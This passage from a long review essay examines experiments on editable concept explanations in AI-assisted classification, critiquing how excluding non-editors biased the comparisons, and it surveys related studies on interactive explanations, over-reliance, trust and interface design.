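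In the email experiment, people with static concepts were much better than the label-only group at rejecting wrong labels, with an odds ratio of 1.99. This advantage did not reappear with the sparrows, where the ratio was 0.95. People with editable concepts rejected wrong labels somewhat more often than people with static ones, but the difference was not significant, and each group judged wrong labels only about 172 times, all on the same four photographs.

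All three groups with AI support also seemed to do worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, although none of these differences was significant after correction. The AI helped only with the birds it labelled correctly.

### How people edited

People edited more than they had with the emails, averaging 9.6 edits each, and they were better at choosing what to edit. They changed 33% of the concepts the model detected wrongly and 5% of those it detected correctly (p < .001). Because 30 of the 86 people never edited anything, the other 56 must have changed about half of the wrong concepts they saw.

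People were right on 88% of the birds where they edited a concept and 79% of those where they did not (p < .001). In case better participants edited more, the researchers also looked only at the 56 people who edited at least once. Their odds of a right answer were still 2.9 times as high on the birds they edited as on the others (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.7). With the emails, the ratio was only about 1.2.

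This is the most direct evidence that editing helped, but there are other possible explanations. Participants chose which birds to edit, and a clear view of a bird makes it easier both to name the species and to notice a wrong box. Someone might also have recognised a Savannah sparrow first and then corrected the boxes, as the instructions asked, in which case the right answer led to the edits.

### Why dropping the non-editors breaks the comparison

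Bogani and colleagues also repeated their main analysis without the 30 people who never edited. Accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than in the label-only group (p = .049) but not the static group (p = .710). The abstract's claim that the interactive component can improve on "non-interpretable AI support" depends heavily on the p-value of .049.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable because each gets a similar mix of careful and hurried participants. Hurried participants probably look less closely at the birds, and in the editable group they are also less likely to click on boxes. Dropping those who never clicked therefore removes many of the weaker participants from that group.

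The other groups have just as many people in a hurry, but they had no controls to ignore, so nobody can identify and remove them. The analysis therefore compares the more engaged part of one group with the whole of another, and editors could do better even if the controls had no effect.

The paper's figures suggest that this happened. The whole editable group averaged 83% and the 56 editors averaged 86%, so the 30 others must have averaged about 77%. Those 30 saw the same label and boxes as the static group, which averaged 82%. Unused controls are unlikely to have made them 5 points worse, so these participants were probably weaker or less attentive to begin with, although chance could explain some of the gap.

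The same problem arose in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs. Among the men given a placebo, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher for those who took it reliably than for those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the gap probably reflected what kind of person takes pills reliably. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) removed most of the gap by adjusting for dozens of measurements of the men's health and habits, taken before and during the trial. The sparrow experiment recorded too little about its participants for a similar adjustment.

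Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that such exclusions can bias a result in any direction and by any amount. About a quarter of the 75 political science experiments they reviewed had dropped cases because of something that happened after the treatment began.

The effect of editing on those who edited can be estimated more fairly. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a vitamin A trial in Indonesia in which a fifth of the children assigned to receive the supplement never did. Analysts compared the children who received it with those in the untreated group who would have received it if assigned to. These untreated children can't be identified individually, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate their average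 outcome.

The same reasoning works for the sparrows if the controls made no difference to people who never touched them. About 35% of the static group would then also have ignored the controls if given them, and those people would have averaged about 77%, like the non-editors.

| | Would edit if they could (65%) | Would not edit (35%) | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable concepts | 86% | about 77% | 83% |
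| Static concepts | about 84.5% | about 77% (assumed) | 82% |
| Difference | about 1.5 points | 0 (assumed) | 1 point |

Comparing the editors with the whole static group suggests a gain of 4 points, but comparing them with similar people suggests a gain of about 1.5. The true effect on editors could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 9.

### Does the email experiment rule out self-selection?

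Bogani and colleagues accept that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. But they argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding non-editors from the email experiment did not improve accuracy by a comparable amount. If the exclusion simply kept the best participants, it should have raised accuracy there too.

Their own regressions show that it did. The table gives the odds of a right answer with editable concepts relative to static ones, so a ratio above 1 favours editing.

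| Experiment | All participants | Without people who never edited | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.94 | 1.16 | 23% |
| Sparrows | 1.08 | 1.47 | 37% |

The increase was only slightly smaller with the emails. It is hard to attribute to editing, because editing could barely correct the email model and people were no more accurate on the emails they edited. Self-selection probably explains most of the 23% increase. If it was equally strong with the sparrows, it would explain more than half of the increase there.

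It may well have been stronger. Attention should matter more for the birds, because someone who skims an email can still draw on years of experience with suspicious messages, while someone who glances at an unfamiliar sparrow has little to go on. Attention also seems to have varied more. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the sparrows, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% for the emails.

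These results don't rule out an effect of editing. The email results show nothing like the 2.9 ratio between edited and unedited birds, and a real benefit would make sense in a task where corrections worked. But the reply doesn't fix the comparison with label-only support, and editors did not do significantly better than people with static concepts, even in the favourable version of the analysis.

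### Wrong concepts next to a correct label

A less prominent analysis is a better argument for editing because it compares the static and editable groups without dropping the people who never edited. Bogani and colleagues looked only at birds the model had labelled correctly and asked whether wrong concepts led people to reject the correct label. They did this only for the sparrows because the email concepts were too subjective to say which were wrong.

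Each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of accepting the correct label by 0.72 when concepts were static, but raised those odds slightly when concepts were editable. The paper's text gives the second odds ratio as 1.12 and its table gives 1.21, but only 1.21 fits the other figures. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = .042).

A plausible reason for this is that people who notice a wrong box in a static display may decide that the system can't process the image properly and reject a correct label. With controls, they can fix the box and find that the label stays the same.

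The evidence is weak, though. Neither trend was significant by itself. The 95% confidence interval for static concepts runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so wrong concepts might have had no effect on that group, or even a positive one. Each trend compares birds with more errors to birds with fewer, and those birds also differ in how hard they are to identify. The difference between the trends is more precise because both groups saw the same birds. But the analysis covered only 16 photographs, and the researchers call it exploratory. Its p-value of .042 is also close to the usual .05 threshold.

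The starting points of the two trends also matter. The next table gives the regression's estimates of how often a typical participant would accept the correct label for a typical bird.

| Wrong concepts | Static concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 91% |
| 1 | 95% | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | 94% |

When every concept was right, people with static concepts were more likely to accept the correct label, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .058). People with editable concepts were more likely to accept it only when there were two errors, and then only slightly. The interaction is therefore not evidence that editing made people better overall at accepting good advice. Across all the correctly labelled birds, the two groups accepted the label at almost the same rate (90% and 89%). Editing controls may also lead people to change a display that is already right.

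Other research also suggests that wrong explanations can undermine correct advice. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 136 people identified bird species with help from an AI whose explanations could be wrong even when its advice was right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

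Small errors may do less harm. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of graphs, using highlights that showed which part of each graph the AI had relied on. People predicted less well when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The study tested highlights rather than concepts, and predicting an AI's answer is a different task from deciding whether to accept it. A display of six boxes is 83% correct with one wrong box and 67% correct with two. If people tolerate errors in concept lists similarly, the second wrong box could matter much more than the first. The sparrow analysis does not account for this possibility because it assumes that each error changes the odds by the same factor.

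### Confidence and trust

People were less confident with the sparrows than with the emails, as the researchers had intended. They gave the highest confidence rating for 12% of their answers, compared with 25% for the emails. People with editable concepts were more confident than people with no support (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, p = .025). No other pair of groups differed significantly, including people who could edit the concepts and people who could only read them (p = 1).

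The researchers also counted how often each person gave the highest rating. The average was 1.5 times out of ten with editable concepts and about 1.1 with static ones, a difference that was close to significant (p = .056). However, their test assumed that the variance of these counts would be about equal to the mean, and it was roughly four times as large because a few people gave the top rating repeatedly while most rarely used it. A test that allowed for this would give much weaker evidence of a difference.

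Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support (p = .076). After the researchers excluded the non-editors, the groups differed significantly on one of the eight questionnaire items. People who had edited agreed less that the system could do the task better than a novice (median 4 on a seven-point scale, against 5 for the label-only group; p = .005). Scores on the same item also fell in the email experiment, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

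But both results depend on the same flawed exclusion, and more attentive people may be harder to impress whether or not they edit. As with the emails, editors did not differ significantly from people with static concepts (p = .118). Bogani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate concepts may undermine trust, but the questionnaire had no separate questions about the concepts and the labels.

### Unequal exclusions

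The final groups were nearly equal in size only because the researchers kept recruiting until they were. They recruited 551 people and excluded 209, of whom 196 had failed at least one attention check. The failures were spread very unevenly across the groups. The percentages in the table are approximate because they leave out the 13 people excluded only for switching browser tabs too often.

| Support | Failed an attention check | Share of the group |
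|---|---|---|
| No support | 130 | about 60% |
| Label-only support | 38 | about 31% |
| Static concepts | 19 | about 18% |
| Editable concepts | 9 | about 9% |

The researchers hid the checks in on-screen text. They suggest that people with no support missed the checks because, unlike the other groups, they were not used to finding information there. If so, the checks partly measured how much text each interface contained, and the people with no support who passed may have been unusually attentive.

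That would make the unaided group look better than it should, so the true benefit of AI support could be larger than the 6 to 10 points reported. It could also be smaller, for example if the people who searched the page for text spent less time looking at the birds. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) describes a closely related problem, in which people quit online experiments at different rates in different conditions, so random assignment no longer guarantees similar groups.

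Because of the imbalance, the researchers also changed how they assigned people. They assigned the first 400 at random, then placed the last 151 in whichever groups still had fewer than 85 eligible participants. They report that analyzing only the first 400 did not change the results. That check addresses the non-random assignment but not the exclusions, which also affected the first 400.

The comparison between static and editable concepts is least affected. Before exclusions, those groups had roughly 105 and 95 people, about what randomly assigning the first 400 would have produced, so few of the late recruits can have joined either. Twice as many people failed the attention checks with static concepts as with editable ones, but the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. If the difference was real, the exclusions removed more inattentive people from the static group, which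 would slightly favour static concepts. Giving everyone the attention checks before assigning them to groups would have avoided the problem.

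## Editing image regions and input features instead of concepts

The case for editable concepts depends on a broader claim that explanations help people more when people can interact with them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites seven papers from 2017 to 2024 that argue for more interactive or conversational explanations. Two experiments tested this claim before the blackjack and email studies, one by letting people choose parts of an image and the other by letting them change facts about a person. Neither found that interaction made people's decisions more accurate, and both suggest ways it might mislead them.

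### Telling a bird classifier where to look

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people choose which parts of a photograph a bird classifier used. The classifier, CHM-Corr, first finds the 50 training photographs that look most like the new one. It then divides the new photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, compares them with the matching patches in each of the 50, and predicts a species from the similarities.

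The static display showed the predicted species and five training photographs of it, with marks linking the patches that matched best. The interactive display added the grid, where people clicked on the patches they wanted the classifier to use. The classifier then repeated the comparison and showed a new label with new matching photographs. In the paper's example, the classifier uses only patches of a cardinal's body and labels the bird a summer tanager. When the user adds the patches containing the beak, the label changes to cardinal.

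Participants only had to accept or reject the classifier's original label for each bird, however many new labels they had seen since. The classifier had mislabelled half of the 600 photographs, so guessing would have been right half the time. The 18 participants were mostly master's and PhD students in machine learning, whom the researchers chose because the interface was complex. The participants made 1,400 decisions in total, in sets of 20.

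| | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 560 | 840 |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Accuracy when the original label was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Accuracy when the original label was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was less than 1 point (p = .749), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6. That range is probably too narrow, because the test appears to treat the 70 sets of decisions as independent, although they came from only 18 people. Furby and colleagues cite the overall result with the two figures swapped, which makes the static display look slightly better.

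A failure to use the controls can't explain the result, because people with the interactive display reran the classifier 1.93 times per photograph on average. By contrast, in Bogani and colleagues' study, participants with editable concepts made fewer than one edit per item, and over a third made none.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that most of the birds were large, clear and centered, so the classifier was usually using the right parts of the image already. They expect steering to help more in cluttered scenes. The second is that the classifier often could not produce the right answer whichever patches people chose. If none of the 50 similar photographs shows the right species, no choice of patches can produce it. In one case, a user's choices changed the label for a chipping sparrow to four other sparrow species in turn, but never to the correct one. The robot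 classifier with missing foot shapes had the same limitation.

### When a wrong label survives an edit

The researchers also grouped the interactive decisions by what happened to the label after people changed the patches. The last column of the table follows from their accuracy figures, because accepting a label is correct only when the label is right.

| Original label | After the user's edits | Correct decisions | Accepted the original label |
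|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong label | 75.21% | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% | 47.45% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11% | 37.89% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43% | 34.57% |

People seem to have treated the edits as a test of the classifier. If the label stayed the same after an edit, they were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. When the unchanged label was wrong, their decisions were only slightly more accurate than chance. With the static display, people accepted about 40% of all wrong labels, so they accepted wrong labels more often than that when an edit left the label unchanged.

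Some of this reassurance was justified. The averages imply that roughly three-quarters of the right labels stayed the same after people's edits, compared with between 28% and 47% of the wrong ones. Since half of the original labels were right, a label that stayed the same was right about 60% to 70% of the time. An edit therefore gave people only weak evidence about whether a label was right. Edits that misled people, because a wrong label stayed the same or a right one changed, may have roughly cancelled out the edits that helped, which would explain why the interactive display made so little difference overall.

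The split does not prove that people accepted wrong labels because the labels survived an edit. A wrong label might survive because the bird looks like the predicted species, which would make the label hard to reject with any display. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording which labels survive a fixed set of edits, then checking how often people with the static display accept those same labels.

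Even when participants' edits had led the classifier to the right species, they still accepted the original wrong label about 35% of the time. The participants were experts in machine learning, not birds, and they saw two candidate labels without being told which was right. Someone who can't tell a lazuli bunting from an indigo bunting may not gain much from seeing both names.

### Changing the facts about a defendant

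Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a much larger test in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, with 1,296 online workers on each of three tasks. Two tasks used profiles of real defendants. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release by missing court or being arrested again. In the other, which used the COMPAS dataset, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and guessed whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

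The static display showed the model's prediction and coloured the features that counted for or against it. These features were seven facts about each defendant, such as age, race and prior arrests, or the ten most important words in each biography.

The interactive display let people change a copy of the defendant's profile with sliders, buttons and menus, for instance by making the defendant ten years older, and watch the prediction update. In a biography, they could delete any word. The interactive display also listed the weight the model gave to each feature, which the static display did not show, so the editing controls were not the only difference.

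Participants studied a few training examples and then judged 20 new cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups of 216, which received different help in the two stages:

| Help during training | Help while judging new cases |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

The most direct comparison is between people who had static explanations in both stages and people who had interactive ones in both. No group saw the model's label without an explanation, so the study can't show what either kind of explanation added to the label alone.

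Liu and colleagues also suspected that most experiments overstate the AI's performance because they test it on cases similar to those it learned from. So they trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Half of each participant's cases were within these ranges, and the other half were younger defendants or shorter biographies. The next table compares the models with people who had no help.

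| Task | People, inside range | Model, inside range | People, outside range | Model, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People did worse than the model alone on cases inside the training range, whichever kind of help they had. Outside that range, the gap was usually smaller and sometimes disappeared, but no group did significantly better than the model. Interactive help did not significantly improve on static help in any task, inside or outside the range.

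The results for defendants are weak evidence against interaction, because no kind of help significantly changed accuracy there. Guessing would be right half the time, and the models were right only about 55% of the time on younger defendants, so even someone who understood them perfectly would have gained little.

The biographies are a better test because the model was far more accurate than unaided people, and people who saw its predictions did better than those who did not on biographies inside the training range. Static and interactive help still worked about equally well. A rough calculation suggests the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, similar to the email experiment.

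Interactive help did not reduce over-reliance either. In the pretrial task, people with interactive help in both stages followed wrong predictions more often than any other group, although not significantly more than people with static help. The interactive groups also took a median of 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, but the others included people who had no help.

### More useful, or only more convincing?

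In both defendant tasks, where the help did not measurably improve accuracy, people who had the interactive display in both stages were significantly more likely than those with static help to say that the assistance was useful. There was no significant difference for biographies, where the model's predictions did improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction made an unfamiliar task feel less difficult.

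Other studies have found similar effects on people's impressions. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people trusted an AI more when they could explore what-if scenarios, but it relied on self-reported trust. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a version people could question in conversation. The conversational version improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but people relied on the AI too much with both. Adding a large language model to the conversation made over-reliance worse. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do.

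The concept studies give mixed evidence about trust. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing often increased trust, sometimes wrongly, but they based this on how often people chose a label the model had shown. Bogani and colleagues used a questionnaire in their experiments, and people who could edit concepts did not report significantly more trust than people who could only read them.

Editing may not have raised trust there because exploring a concept display reveals the model's mistakes, which gives people reasons for doubt as well as reassurance. The model infers concepts from the input, so anyone who can see stripes on a bird will notice when the model has missed them. A defendant's age and number of arrests come from records, so participants had no way to catch errors of this kind.

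### Age, race and existing beliefs

Interaction may also strengthen what people already believe. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues had 15 students think aloud as they worked through the tasks. The students tended to reject the model's prediction when the explanation contradicted their intuition. One overrode the prediction because drug offences seemed minor. Another could not accept that a violent offence made the model more likely to predict that someone would comply with the terms of release.

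Some participants ignored the controls unless the researchers prompted them, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a demonstration video and a reminder to use the controls before the main experiment.

At the end of that experiment, they asked people who had judged defendants to name the three features that most influenced their decisions. They compared everyone who had used the interactive display at any stage with everyone who had seen only the static one. The table lists the significant differences beside the three features most strongly correlated with what defendants actually did.

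| Task | Most predictive features | Interactive users named more often | Interactive users named less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Prior failure to appear, prior arrests, prior convictions | Age, offence type | Prior convictions |
| Reoffending | Prior crimes, age, race | Race, sex | Charge degree |

Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction drew people's attention to demographic details, particularly age and race, and away from the features that best predicted the outcome. They suggest this could reinforce existing biases and help explain why interaction did not improve accuracy.

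The pretrial results fit that account fairly well. Interactive users put more weight on age and less on prior convictions, although most people in both groups still named the most predictive features. The reoffending results fit less well. Interactive users shifted from charge degree towards race, but race was one of the three most predictive features in that dataset, as the researchers acknowledge, and charge degree was not. Naming race therefore does not show that someone misread the data, though a court might have good reasons to forbid its use.

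The researchers ranked the importance of features by their correlation with the true outcome, not by the weight the model gave them. Someone who named a feature outside the top three might still have understood the model correctly, since a model can rely on features that are not the best predictors.

The researchers asked about important features only at the end, so they also can't tell whether people brought these beliefs to the task or picked them up from the model. The interactive display showed the weight of every feature, including age and race, and let people watch predictions change as they altered the features. A person with no strong views could have learned to use race this way. Either case would be worrying in a courtroom, but it is confirmation bias only if people already held the beliefs.

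There is little evidence that the shift harmed decisions. In the pretrial task, when people disagreed with the model, those who had interactive help while judging cases were wrong more often than those who had it only in training, but the difference was not significant. The risk is still plausible. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), which had birders rate static and interactive mock-ups, warns that people might keep changing an input until the explanation matches their preconceptions.

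### Do these risks apply to concepts?

Editing a concept can correct the model when the concept is wrong. Changing a defendant's age only shows what the model would predict for a hypothetical defendant, because the recorded age is already right. The defendant experiment therefore tests only probing and doesn't rule out a benefit from correction. Choosing image patches falls between probing and correction, because a person can steer the classifier away from the background but can't add information about the bird.

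Interaction may help more when the mistake is in the explanation itself. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) asked people to check a language model's step-by-step reasoning. They identified the wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with plain text. The graph also laid the reasoning out differently, so some of the gain may not come from interaction. Still, finding a wrong step is more like finding a wrong concept than like changing facts about a defendant, so the result suggests that the two earlier experiments do not settle the question for every kind of explanation.

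Concepts that people can easily check should be less likely to reinforce existing beliefs. A person who wants a bird to be a Savannah sparrow can still see that its chest is plain, but someone who distrusts an email can more easily decide that it lacks an "operational tone". The risk also depends on whether people already hold a belief. Few of the people who sorted sparrows are likely to have had strong opinions about them, whereas a doctor may suspect melanoma before looking at the model's concepts. The experiments with editable concepts mostly used tasks in which this risk was low, so they provide little evidence about how serious it would be in medicine or law.

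False reassurance carries over more directly. In the invented sparrow example, the model wrongly predicts Le Conte's sparrow because it missed the stripes. Suppose a user tests this label by switching off the white throat. The label stays the same, but this edit could not have changed it, because the white throat was evidence for Savannah and removing it strengthens the case for Le Conte's. An edit tests a label only if the edit counts against that label, and a display of coloured boxes does not show how much each box affects the prediction.

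Even a user who corrects every concept can be falsely reassured if the list leaves out something important. Correcting every concept barely improved the email model, so most of its wrong labels would probably have stayed wrong. This made it risky to tell participants, as the instructions did, that seeing whether the label changed "may help you decide how much to trust the system's classification".

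If false reassurance matters, editing should do more harm when correcting the concepts leaves a wrong label in place than when it changes the label. The results weakly suggest this. With the emails, the odds of rejecting a wrong label were about 25% lower with editable concepts than with static ones. With the sparrows, where full correction fixed every label, the odds were about 36% higher. Neither difference was significant, and the gap between them could also be due to chance (p ≈ .12).

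A more direct test would split people's decisions by whether their edits changed the label, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Bogani and colleagues do not report this split, but their data are public, so other researchers may be able to check whether people also found wrong labels more convincing when edits to the concepts left those labels unchanged.

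## Designing the explanation interface

An editable display can differ from a static one in many ways besides its controls, such as how many concepts it lists and how it shows their influence. Researchers have tested few of these choices directly. In the broadest comparison, *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi and colleagues had 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning try 12 mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier.

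### What people thought of 12 mock-ups

The mock-ups covered three kinds of explanation, each in four versions: a heatmap of the photograph, a bar chart of concepts, and a set of typical image regions called prototypes.

| Version | What people could do |
|---|---|
| Static | Read the explanation |
| Filtering | Move a slider to hide less important parts |
| Overlays | Hover to link a concept to its place on the bird, or a place to its name |
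| Counterfactuals | Change the bird, for instance from red wings to blue, and see the explanation and prediction update |

People ranked overlays significantly higher than the static and counterfactual versions. Twelve of the 24 said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, while 12 found the counterfactuals overwhelming. The interactive features they liked best therefore changed how they viewed the explanation without changing the model's input. Still, 20 people said the counterfactuals helped them understand the model's reasoning more broadly.

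Static concept explanations confused 16 people. Six of them came to understand the explanations more accurately by editing the bird and watching the bars change. One said this helped them understand that the crossed-out concepts in the chart were ones the bird did not have. A short legend might have made that just as clear.

The researchers did not measure whether any version helped people identify birds. The counterfactuals also changed the photograph, so one edit could move several bars at once. In a concept bottleneck model, changing one concept leaves the others unchanged, which should be easier to follow.

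Panigrahi and colleagues make three recommendations. First, the default static view should be good enough for a first reading, so that people can choose whether to interact. Second, designers should keep the number of possible edits small. The mock-ups had six menus with two options each, which made 64 possible birds, and six on-off concepts also have 64 combinations. Third, the controls should not interact in confusing ways, which might mean allowing only one edit at a time.

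In 61 of 72 trials with counterfactuals, people already changed one part of the bird and changed it back before trying another. But strictly limiting people to one changed concept at a time would suit probing better than correction, since someone who notices two wrong concepts needs to fix both. A button that restores the model's original values would make it easy to test one concept at a time without preventing larger corrections.

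### How many concepts to show

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 125 online workers handled lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Some workers marked the concepts they could see in each photograph. The interface updated a score for each of four classes as they marked, and they guessed which class a model had predicted. Other workers saw example images instead of concepts.

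| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Share of the concepts in the image that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| How often the class that scored highest on people's answers matched the model's prediction | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

People spent more time overall on longer lists but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more concepts, which could be partly because longer lists may include concepts that are harder to spot.

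The study in the last row shows a risk of editable displays. The researchers chose images for which the recorded concept values always led to the class the model predicted, so perfect answers would have scored 100%. People's own answers scored about 64%, barely more than the 60% for people who saw only example images and needed just 11.6 seconds per image. People have less to do when the interface starts with the model's detections, because they only have to find the mistakes. But someone who re-enters the whole list could easily make it worse.

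Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after showing them how much more accurate the longer ones were. Because 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, they advise keeping explanations under 32 concepts. That limit seems too high for an editable display, since recognition fell by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts and about 73% of participants preferred 16 or fewer.

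Bogani and colleagues used six concepts to limit mental effort. They note that tasks with more than two classes usually need more concepts, and suggest showing people only a selection. But the selection may leave out the concept the model got wrong. A safer design would put the concepts that most affect the current label at the top and let people open the rest.

### On-off boxes or sliders

The blackjack players and dermatologists in the experiments by Furby and colleagues used sliders, while people in the email and sparrow experiments clicked boxes. Bogani and colleagues criticise sliders for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10, because a value of 0.6 has no clear meaning. No experiment has compared sliders with boxes on the same task.

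Sliders can also mislead people who move them only a little. In the invented sparrow example, the model gives the striped chest a value of -0.2 and predicts Le Conte's sparrow. If someone drags the slider to 0.05, the score rises from -0.55 to -0.05, but the label stays the same. They might conclude that stripes don't matter, although the label would change at any value above 0.075. With a box, one click sets the concept to +1, which changes the label.

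The best control depends on the concept. A slider or number field makes sense for a quantity that people can read or measure, such as a card total or a temperature. For a concept that is either present or absent, a checkbox is better, ideally with an "unsure" option.

### Showing how much each concept matters

People in the email and sparrow experiments knew which class each concept favoured but not how strongly. Those who could edit the concepts could find out by clicking, while the others had to guess. The display could have shown the strength of each concept to everyone.

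Bars are probably a better way than numerical weights to show how much each concept influences a prediction. Panigrahi and colleagues used bars because earlier research had found that people dislike numerical coefficients. Undetected concepts would need bars too, because a concept's absence also counts as evidence in the email and sparrow models.

Even with bars, people would have to calculate whether a mistake could change the label. The computer can instead reverse each concept in turn and mark the ones that would change the label. For the invented sparrow, it would mark the striped chest and the warm-coloured chest but not the white throat. This shows people the result of every single-concept probe without a click. It also keeps them from being falsely reassured when a label survives an edit that could never have changed it.

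The marks don't show when two concepts can change the label together but neither can alone. Eight concepts form 28 pairs, too many to list on the screen, so editing is more useful when the model often gets several concepts wrong at once.

These marks are untested, and neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues compared displays with and without weights. Liu and colleagues added weights and editing together, so we can't tell the two effects apart from their results. If a static display with marks did as well as an editable one, readers could get most of the benefit of probing without controls.

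### Flagging doubtful concepts

The blue and grey boxes don't show the model's confidence in each concept, so people can't tell which concepts to check first. A paler colour or a question mark could flag the uncertain ones. In the robot and Sudoku tests in *Measuring What Matters*, checking a few uncertain concepts often achieved more for the effort than checking all of them.

There is some evidence that showing uncertainty also helps people. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people one of six kinds of support while they planned meals for someone with diabetes. Accuracy rose significantly for those who saw how confident the AI was (p = .004). It did not rise significantly for those who had to enter their own confidence (p = .674) or consider questions from the AI (p = .302). However, each group had only 18 people, and a significant result in one group but not another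 does not show that the first kind of support works better. In addition, the confidence ratings applied to the AI's answers, not to separate concepts.

Before flagging weak detections, designers should check that they are wrong more often than strong ones. The detector scores in the email and sparrow models are not probabilities, so a score near zero need not mean an even chance of error. A detector can also be confidently wrong. The email model missed nearly every attachment request, and many of those misses may have looked certain. For such a concept, a standing note that the system often misses it would be more useful than flags on individual emails.

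A doubtful concept is most worth checking when reversing it would change the label. In the sparrow example, the striped chest is the weakest detection and one of the two concepts that could change the prediction, so it is the only concept the interface should flag.

### Permitting, inviting or requiring edits

About a third of the people with editable concepts never used the controls, so Bogani and colleagues conclude that offering them is not enough. Requiring people to use the controls would solve that problem but might create others.

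In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. In half of the conditions, people had to fix every mistake by adding or deleting boxes, and were told that the system would learn from this. In the other half, they only said whether the boxes were right. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total, so the difference must have come from making corrections or from believing that the system was learning. The researchers suspect that the effort of fixing mistakes makes them easier to remember.

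A follow-up weakens this result. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, combined two new groups with two from the original experiment, 107 people in total. According to the abstract, corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in this analysis. The only effect found was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse over time.

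The same paper describes two new experiments that compare static and editable explanations, with 144 online workers and 94 people from a university computer science department. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that mattered most. One group only reviewed its output, another also corrected its labels, and a third corrected both the labels and the highlighting. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how accurate they thought the system was, or in how relevant they found the highlighted words.

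Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because a face is either in a photograph or not, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most. They suggest that fixing an obvious mistake draws attention to the system's failings, while choosing words feels more like teaching it. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different material and gave people different work to do. If the explanation is right, correcting a concept like "striped chest" should damage trust more than correcting an email's "operational tone". Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference in overall trust in either task.

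These studies can't show whether editable explanations improve decisions, because the classifier never updated its label after an edit and the passages were easy enough that people rarely needed its help. The studies do suggest that editing an explanation doesn't necessarily reduce trust.

The most promising compromise is to leave editing optional but ask people to check a doubtful concept when it could change the label. They would then see the request only occasionally and have a clear reason to respond.

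### Frustration, control and willingness to use the system

Editing might be worth offering even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because people who see that a system has misread something may resent having no way to correct it.

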